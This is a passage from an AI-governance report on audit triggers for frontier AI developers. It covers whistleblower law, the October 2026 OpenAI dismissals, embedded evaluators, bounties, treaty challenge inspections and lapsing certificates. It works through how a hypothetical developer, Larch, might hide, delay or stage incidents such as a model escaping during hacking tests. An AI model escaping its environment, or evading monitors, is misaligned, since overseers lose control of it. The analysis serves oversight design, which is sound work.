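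Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects safety warnings only about risks that meet its definition of a catastrophe. Nobody has to have been hurt yet, but someone at OpenAI who learned about the server takeover in June would have had to connect it to such a catastrophe, or to a breach of SB 53, before relying on the law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

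This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a report, and directors can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But the company still investigates itself, and SB 53 doesn't require it to forward the report to the state. Anonymity also offers little protection when only two engineers saw the event. A formal channel is still better than none. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that the inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct as OpenAI's chief executive, which ended in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

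#### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It covers people who learned about a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees and former staff, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Reports can concern potential breaches and attempts to conceal breaches, so the directive is well suited to reports of a suppressed trigger. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger.

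The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, which helps staff who are afraid to be named. The follow-up questions also help filter out false reports, because an investigator can ask for details, such as the name of a server or the time of a test, that someone who made up a report would struggle to supply.

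The Directive's protection is limited in practice because many frontier developers employ most of their researchers in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but EU law probably won't get her job back if an American employer dismisses her under American law.

#### Federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its standard is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard suits frontier AI because many of its most serious risks aren't illegal yet. They add that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, so courts wouldn't have to invent a meaning for it.

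The bill hasn't become law. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on November 5. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating at the start of December. Both will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed them.

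It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act will include staff protections. The Great American AI Act, the draft it came from, contained some, but its sponsors later split it into 11 bills. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan might advance her revised version of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. The bill's proposed channel for reports from the public would let employees send tips, but it wouldn't by itself stop an employer from firing them for doing so.

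#### Proving retaliation

An employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Reporting to Congress may not prevent retaliation either. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley's office published his letter to Meta about an allegation that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with a Senate committee. In the letter, Grassley relays the whistleblowers' side and asks Meta to say if it disagrees.

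SB 53 deals with this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The EU Directive also makes the employer justify its decision. These rules help a worker who goes to court, but a lawsuit can take years, and other employees will notice the dismissal long before a judge rules.

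### Is it safe to talk to the company's own evaluator?

An outside evaluator may be the most useful person for an engineer to tell, because the evaluator understands the technology, already has access to some records, and can ask for others without a court order. But an evaluator hired by the company isn't on SB 53's list of recipients. Larch's engineer would clearly be protected if she told the attorney general about the escape, but probably not if she told Larch's auditor.

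The EU Directive partly solves this by letting a company have a third party run its internal reporting channel. If Larch chose its evaluator for that role, a report to the evaluator would count as a protected internal report. Otherwise, the engineer's protection depends mainly on her contract and Larch's confidentiality rules. Lawmakers could fix this by adding outside auditors to the list of people who can receive protected reports, and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential.

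#### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni says he also helped investigate it.

The most detailed account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had examined the breach, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on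 disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Two of the three say OpenAI told them the reason was their contact with outside safety organisations. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him "because of the way I communicated with METR" but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove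 her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It describes a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' public letter about their dismissals mentioned. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports a further statement from OpenAI that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the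 company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal particularly unclear.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke, so an outsider can't tell whether the company punished a leak, safety advocacy, or some of both. The disappearing messages may have removed evidence that could have settled the question. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is a fair defence, but a company investigating a leak would understandably find missing messages suspicious.

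Whoever is right, employees who don't know which conversation or app got their colleagues fired are safest saying less to every evaluator. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is an interested party, but his claim is plausible, and OpenAI could have reduced the fear by publishing clear rules straight away. In their letter, which the blogger thezvi quotes, the researchers asked for such rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

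In their letter, House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The deadline for an answer was November 13, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

#### New rules for embedded evaluators

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors' access can include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

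A company can still limit what an auditor publishes from conversations with its staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

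The rule is a reasonable filter against gossip and malicious claims, but it works badly for a suppressed trigger, because an engineer's word may be the only evidence that a ticket was never written. If only two people knew, asking the company to confirm the claim could also reveal who made it. A better rule would let the evaluator pass an uncorroborated claim to a regulator in confidence while keeping it out of the public report.

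Anthropic has given its staff a clearer rule, which they can look up. They should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architecture, which the company says has a high risk of leaking. But the OpenAI dispute centred on architecture, since the dismissed researchers had warned that new designs could make models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry might have to take it somewhere other than METR.

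### Filtering false and malicious reports

Some false reports from staff are honest mistakes and others are malicious. The available filters catch different kinds of false report, and some would also discourage true ones.

#### Reasonable belief

Laws with this standard protect an employee who makes a false report if she honestly believed it and had sensible reasons to, but not if she knew it was false or had no basis for it. If Larch's engineer saw what looked like a model's request reach a public website and reported an escape, such a law would protect her even if the request turned out to come from another program.

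This filter discourages few honest people, particularly when the law also protects early suspicions. Requiring proof would be a serious mistake, because the proof is usually in records that the employee isn't allowed to copy. But the filter only determines who deserves protection, so investigators still have to spend time on a mistaken report before they know it is mistaken.

#### Penalties for knowing falsehood

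The EU Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States. These penalties make sense for an invented attack or a forged transcript, but they become dangerous when the accused company can use them as a threat. A developer with a large legal department could accuse every critic of lying, and most employees couldn't afford to contest the accusation in court.

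A safer rule would let only a public authority seek the penalty, and only with evidence that the person knew the report was false. An unproven report shouldn't count as a false one. Otherwise, the companies that destroyed the most evidence would be best able to punish whoever reported them.

#### Corroboration before an intrusive audit

A regulator can make a small check before deciding whether to ignore a report or send in a full audit team. For example, it can compare the claim with a network operator's records or ask for one set of transcripts.

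To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a regulator receives 100 staff reports, 30 of which describe real hidden incidents. A cheap check supports 80% of the true reports and wrongly supports 10% of the others. The regulator then audits 24 real incidents and seven false alarms, so about 77% of its audits are justified, compared with 30% if it audited every report. If an audit costs $1 million and a check costs $20,000, checking first cuts the total cost from $100 million to $33 million.

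The drawback is that the check fails to support six real incidents. These probably skew towards incidents that the developer hid carefully, since those would leave less for a quick check to find. The regulator should therefore keep unsupported reports on file instead of dismissing them, and look again if a second employee describes something similar.

Checking a report can also expose its source. If the regulator asks Larch for the transcripts of one test on one afternoon, Larch can probably guess which of the two engineers talked. If it asks for every hacking test from that quarter, and 60 people worked on those tests, Larch learns much less about who the source is. The broader request takes more work to answer, but it is worth doing when it prevents a dismissal that would frighten everyone else.

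#### Confidentiality for the accused

The EU Directive also protects the identity of people named in a report during an investigation, which limits the damage a false accusation can do to a manager. Keeping companies' names confidential too would remove much of the reward for a malicious report, since a rival or an investor betting against Larch's shares gains little from an allegation that isn't made public.

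But secrecy can also hide inaction. An engineer who reports an escape and sees nothing for six months may conclude that the regulator ignored her, and her colleagues may decide not to report incidents themselves. Private updates reduce this problem, and the Directive generally requires authorities to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. A time limit on the secrecy would also help, at least for serious incidents that the investigators have confirmed.

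### Would bounties help?

Several US programmes pay people for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. The Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, pays 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, although the reward often arrives about a decade after the tip.

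Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in industries where such claims weren't available. The researchers found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so money may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money matters.

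In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year. So many tips from two senders are easy to recognise and set aside, but a small AI safety office would need a way to do this from the start.

A bounty based on penalties would probably be too small to persuade an AI researcher to speak up. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a share of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, and the researcher would get it only if the state won. A single maximum penalty wouldn't qualify for a bounty under the SEC's threshold. If a researcher has $2 million in equity and a 20% chance of losing it by speaking up, the expected loss is $400,000. Compensating researchers for pay and equity lost to retaliation would address that risk more directly.

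A bounty could also encourage employees to manufacture triggers. Unlike a developer that stages an incident, an employee doesn't have to pay for the audit that follows. That makes a zero in the earlier formula, so inventing an incident is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the expected penalty. With a $300,000 reward and a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be $3 million to deter someone who cared only about money, and few employees could pay that.

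A regulator could reduce this danger by paying a bounty for evidence that a developer hid an incident, but not for evidence of the incident itself. One engineer can leave a hole in a test environment and wait for a model to escape, but can't easily make the company's managers cover it up. Reducing the award for employees who delay reporting without explanation would also discourage them from waiting for a small concealment to grow into one that earns more.

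## Which trigger rules are hard to manipulate in either direction?

A developer can manipulate an audit trigger that depends on its own conduct or its own account of that conduct. Audits on a fixed or random schedule don't have this weakness, but they can come months after a serious event. Rules that respond faster need a signal that an event has occurred, and whoever supplies that signal may be able to withhold or fake it.

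The table rates seven designs. "Strong" means that a developer or a rival would find it hard to manipulate the start of an audit in that way. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these designs on AI developers. The dollar figures are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Design | Suppression | Delay | Relabelling | Manufacturing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual audit | Strong | Strong, but the wait can be a year | Strong | Strong | $1 million or more for a moderate audit |
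| Random audit | Strong | Strong, but the wait can be longer | Strong | Strong | Same per audit, plus disruption |
| Outside signal | Weak for internal events, otherwise strong | Same | Moderate | Moderate, because rivals can fake signals | Low until a signal arrives |
| Regulator or expert-panel discretion | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Permanent expert staff |
| Challenge inspection | Moderate, because somebody has to suspect | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, because rivals can abuse it | Low if rare |
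| Embedded evaluator | Strong where the evaluator has access | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| Lapsing certificate | Moderate | Strong once somebody finds the change | Weak if the conditions are vague | Moderate | Low until it lapses, then a new review |

### Fixed and random dates

An annual audit takes place whatever Larch reports. But Larch knows the date, so it can run its riskiest tests just after the auditor leaves and tidy up before the next visit. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for years partly because the company knew in advance how they would be tested. An auditor can reduce this problem by examining records from the whole year, if Larch hasn't altered them.

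Random dates prevent Larch from preparing, but they also lengthen the average wait between an event and the next audit. Suppose a regulator can afford one audit of Larch a year. With a fixed date, the average wait is six months. If the regulator instead draws lots every month, with a 1 in 12 chance of an audit, the average wait is 12 months. The wait is longer because random dates leave some long gaps, and an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The chance that two full years will pass without an audit is 12%.

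In return, Larch can never rule out an audit in any given month. In the three months after an audit, the chance of another is 23% under the monthly draw, compared with zero under a fixed schedule. A sensible compromise is to keep the annual audit and add a few short, unannounced visits.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

Random selection also sends inspectors to places where nothing is wrong. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) examines how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which normally decides for itself which plants to inspect.

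In the experiment, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, reports in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that each plant in the first group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that inspections roughly doubled, from two to four per plant a year.

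The plants with extra inspections improved their compliance only slightly. In 3ie's preliminary analysis, inspectors cited them for more violations, but Duflo and colleagues found that the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten.

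The researchers then used a model to estimate the effects of other rules. In the model, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), they estimated that the average inspection in the extra-inspection group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach the extreme polluters that face the heaviest penalties.

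The factor of three depends on the model's assumptions, but it is still a good argument for letting regulators use their judgement. The argument is more persuasive because Duflo and colleagues describe the regulator's information about pollution as poor, which suggests that even a weak signal was worth following.

An AI regulator might have a worse problem, because the developer could be the source of the signal. There are also only a few frontier developers, so the harder choice is what to examine inside each one. Suppose Larch ran 200 hacking tests last quarter, a model escaped in ten of them, and an auditor has time to review 20. To borrow the factor of three from Gujarat, suppose that an honest signal makes a targeted review three times as likely as a random one to find an escape. If Larch has corrupted the signal, it leads only to clean tests. The table gives the average number of escapes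 the auditor would find:

| How the auditor picks 20 tests | Honest signal | Corrupted signal |
|---|---|---|
| All targeted | 3 | 0 |
| Half targeted, half random | About 2 | About 0.5 |
| All random | 1 | 1 |

With a corrupted signal, the mixed approach still has a 43% chance of finding at least one escape. A regulator that trusts its information should target most of its reviews but keep some random ones in case that trust is misplaced.

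### Auditors that the company doesn't choose

A reliable start date does little good if the auditor then writes whatever the company wants. Gujarat had this problem too. Since 1996 it has required its more polluting plants to get a yearly audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves.

On paper, the system had good safeguards. The state certified the auditors and could withdraw the certificate for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

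For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
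- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

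Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. The improvement therefore came from the rules rather than from better auditors. But the experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. The researchers argue that the changes support one another. Without the repeat visits, for example, a plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor.

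Parts of this would be hard to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the same chemical at the same pipe ten days later, but two good auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also works best with many auditors, and only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer. Central payment and repeat checks of factual claims look more practical. Illinois's auditing law includes neither independent assignment nor central payment, since each developer hires its own auditor.

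### Challenge inspections

A party to an agreement can demand a challenge inspection of another party that it suspects of a violation. The inspection doesn't depend on the suspected party confessing, but a hostile party can use it to spy on or harass the other. Two arms-control treaties balance these risks in opposite ways.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member country demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The accused may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border.

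The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council vote for it within 96 hours. The request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network or from a country's own technical means, such as satellites. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

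Suppose half of a council's members oppose an inspection, a quarter support it and the rest abstain. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the nuclear rule. An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the first rule and the accused under the second. The chemical weapons rule reduces the chance of missing a violation but allows more needless inspections, while the nuclear rule does the opposite. Under the nuclear treaty, the default reverses after the inspectors' first progress report, which is due within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

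Each rule suits the evidence an honest accuser is likely to have. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, and the test ban treaty gives every member access to data from a worldwide network of sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty, *Article IV*, describes the network's wide coverage as a deterrent to evasion. A factory that secretly makes chemical weapons may give off no signal detectable from abroad.

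A model that escapes inside a developer's own network is more like the factory. A rule that required technical evidence before any inspection would exclude most hidden incidents. It would probably be better to let an inspection start on reasonable suspicion and deal with abuse afterwards. Both treaties offer ways to deal with abuse. The chemical weapons council can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost. The nuclear council can charge a country for preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to serve on the council.

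Inspected countries can also protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation, but the test ban treaty forbids them from using this right to conceal a violation. A similar rule for AI would let Larch hide the design of a new model but not the logs of its escape.

It would be risky to copy the nuclear treaty's rule that no country has to accept two inspections at once. A government friendly to the country could in theory request a harmless inspection to block a serious one, though this would be difficult because the request would still need evidence and 30 votes. Larch could block a serious audit much more easily if it could trigger an audit by filing a self-report and the rules allowed only one audit at a time.

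### Why non-use is ambiguous

Nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty came into force in 1997. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations. Governments may also have suspected violations but decided that a formal demand was too risky. The accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, the accused country might retaliate, and an inspection that found nothing would be embarrassing.

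There have been many accusations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its base in Guantanamo Bay, but nobody used a challenge inspection to settle the matter. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Governments were clearly suspicious in this case, so the lack of a request can't mean that they saw no problem.

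These cases count against the most comforting explanation, but they don't show that the right is useless, since nobody knows how many violations it has deterred. The record of the nuclear treaty is even less informative, because its voting rule has never been used in a real case. The treaty can't come into force until all 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, haven't.

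If AI developers accepted challenge inspections and nobody demanded one for ten years, outsiders would struggle to tell why. Regular practice inspections would at least show whether the procedure works, and a confidential count of requests that governments considered and dropped would show whether they were afraid to use it.

### Combining several signals

A regulator doesn't have to rely on one source. Suppose that self-reports catch 50% of serious events, staff reports catch 30% and outsiders catch 20%. If the three sources are independent and any one of them can start an audit, all three miss an event only 28% of the time:

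0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

The combination therefore catches 72%. Even if Larch stopped reporting anything, staff and outsiders would together catch 44%.

Assuming that the three sources are independent overstates the detection rate, because a developer that hides an event usually tries to block every source. Suppose Larch tries to hide 40% of its serious events. It self-reports none of these, its frightened staff report only 10%, and outsiders notice only 5%. Together, the three sources then catch about 15% of the hidden events. Even if they catch enough of the other events to keep their overall rates at 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined rate falls from 72% to 62%. In the worst case, staff and outsiders notice only events that Larch has already reported, and the combined rate is 50%, the same as with self-reports alone.

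The overall rate can therefore look acceptable while the regulator misses most of the events that Larch wants to hide. To keep the channels separate, the regulator needs Larch staff who can report without their managers' knowledge and outside records that Larch can't edit.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose that in a quarter when nothing serious happens, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm from Larch's own reports, 10% from staff and 15% from outsiders. With independent sources, the results are:

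| What starts an audit | Serious events caught | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A self-report | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 72% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 25% | 3% |

If any one source is enough to trigger an audit, six developers with nothing to hide would together face six or seven false alarms a year. At $1 million an audit, that is expensive but affordable. The demand on auditors' time may be a bigger problem than the money.

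Requiring two sources nearly eliminates false alarms, including manufactured ones, since a rival would have to fake two signals. But it catches half as many serious events as self-reports alone, and Larch could defeat it by silencing one source. A better rule would let any one signal start a limited check, like the one suggested for staff reports, and would begin a full audit if the check supports the signal or if Larch can't produce the records. Without the second condition, Larch could stop the process by deleting records.

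### Certificates that lapse

Under most triggers, a developer can avoid an audit by staying silent. A certificate that expires can reverse this incentive, because the developer needs a new audit to keep it. In addition to the expiring audit findings described earlier, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from. Together, these proposals would mean that a developer could lose government sales if it let its audit lapse.

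Suppose a government buys AI services only from developers with a valid certificate. One developer, Larch, has a certificate that lists the exact version of its model, the safeguards that must stay on, and the tasks its staff may use the model for internally. If Larch switches off a safeguard in March, the certificate lapses in March, even if nobody finds out until June. If somebody does find out then, the delay will have gained Larch little, because it will have been selling without a valid certificate for three months.

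Somebody still has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a product's settings and its responses to outside requests. This would catch some changes to a released product but few changes to internal use. If the certificate also expires after six months whatever happens, Larch can't keep it indefinitely by staying silent about changes that monitoring misses.

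The main weakness is that Larch can relabel changes. If the certificate lapses after any "material change", Larch can call a change immaterial. Conditions that an engineer can check, such as a list of safeguards, are harder to dispute, but strict conditions can produce too many lapses. If Larch makes 200 changes a year and 5% of them break a condition, it needs ten limited audits. At $300,000 to $600,000 each, those would cost $3 million to $6 million a year. A short review of the changed part would cost less, but a series of small changes should still eventually lead to a full audit.

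A developer could also break a condition on purpose to bring in an auditor at a convenient time. The developer would gain little, because the new review would only restore a certificate it already had.

### Taking the profit out of manufactured triggers

A regulator can take away the incentive to manufacture triggers without proving anyone's intent. Larch stages an escape because it expects to benefit from the resulting audit, and four rules would remove most of that benefit.

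Larch shouldn't choose the auditor, the date or the scope. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors' mandate has to follow the request. That is reasonable when one country accuses another, but if an audit covered only what Larch had reported about itself, Larch would in effect have chosen its scope. The regulator should pick the auditor, who should start with the reported event but be free to follow the evidence elsewhere.

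The audit should also cover the period before the event, ideally back to the last audit. If staff prepared the escape, the evidence will date from the weeks before it.

A triggered audit shouldn't end in a general clean finding. If the auditor reports only on the escape and states that limit on the first page, Larch can't use the report to impress investors.

Finally, a triggered audit shouldn't replace a scheduled one. Otherwise Larch could stage a small incident in May to avoid a broader examination in June.

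In the earlier example, Larch expected to gain $5 million from an audit that cost it $1 million. If these rules cut the gain to $500,000, staging an escape loses money even if Larch has no chance of being caught.

The rules also make an honest report riskier for a developer, because a long look-back may uncover other problems. To avoid discouraging honest developers, the regulator should apply the same look-back to scheduled audits and to audits that start with a tip. Larch would then face the same questions eventually, whether or not it reported the escape.

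None of this stops a developer that stages an incident to slow down its rivals, because it benefits from their delay, not from its own audit. If an agreement lets one company's report pause work at others, an independent party should confirm the event before the pause begins, or at least within a few days.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works at the developer with continuing access, may notice an event before anyone decides how to describe it. This makes suppression, delay and relabelling harder. It could also make staging an event harder, because the evaluator might see the preparations. But the developer usually decides which systems the evaluator can see, and an evaluator who works with the developer's staff every day may start to share their view of events.

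In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CNBC, 2026).

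Anthropic acted first, announcing in mid-September that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. They would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also discussing pilots of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in early October and signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. CNBC's and NPR's reports describe no comparable arrangements at the other four signatories, so the accord's effect on them was unclear in the weeks after they signed it.

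#### Who pays?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. The companies also have a separate partnership, under which Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude so that they could help clients adopt it. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this possible conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, but the companies should have disclosed it.

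Anthropic accepts that its arrangement isn't a long-term answer. It wrote on its blog that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The Gujarat experiment with randomly assigned auditors gives some support to pooled funding, although paying auditors centrally was only one of its four changes.

Non-profits can avoid the problem by raising their own money. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

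Licensing could give evaluators more independence, depending on who chooses and pays them. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, warns that without government oversight evaluators may start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. In September, California's governor signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. One sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

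#### Who decides what the public learns?

Companies want to protect trade secrets, and evaluators need to say what they found. NPR reports that evaluators have no common standards for what a report must include or may leave out. The agreements from the autumn haven't settled this. OpenAI can limit what Apollo publishes from conversations with staff, and METR's November study of Anthropic appeared with many redactions.

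Evaluators can still publish the conditions they worked under, which rarely involves secrets. Several follow a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose details of their access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it only four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Such disclosures let readers judge how much weight SecureBio's findings deserve, even though they can't see everything it saw.

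Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator could use both, and let the embedded evaluators call in the outside auditors when they find something serious. None of the pledges from September clearly gives evaluators that power. A developer can also end the arrangement, perhaps just when the evaluator has started asking difficult questions. To discourage this, a regulator could treat the early removal of an embedded evaluator as an audit trigger.
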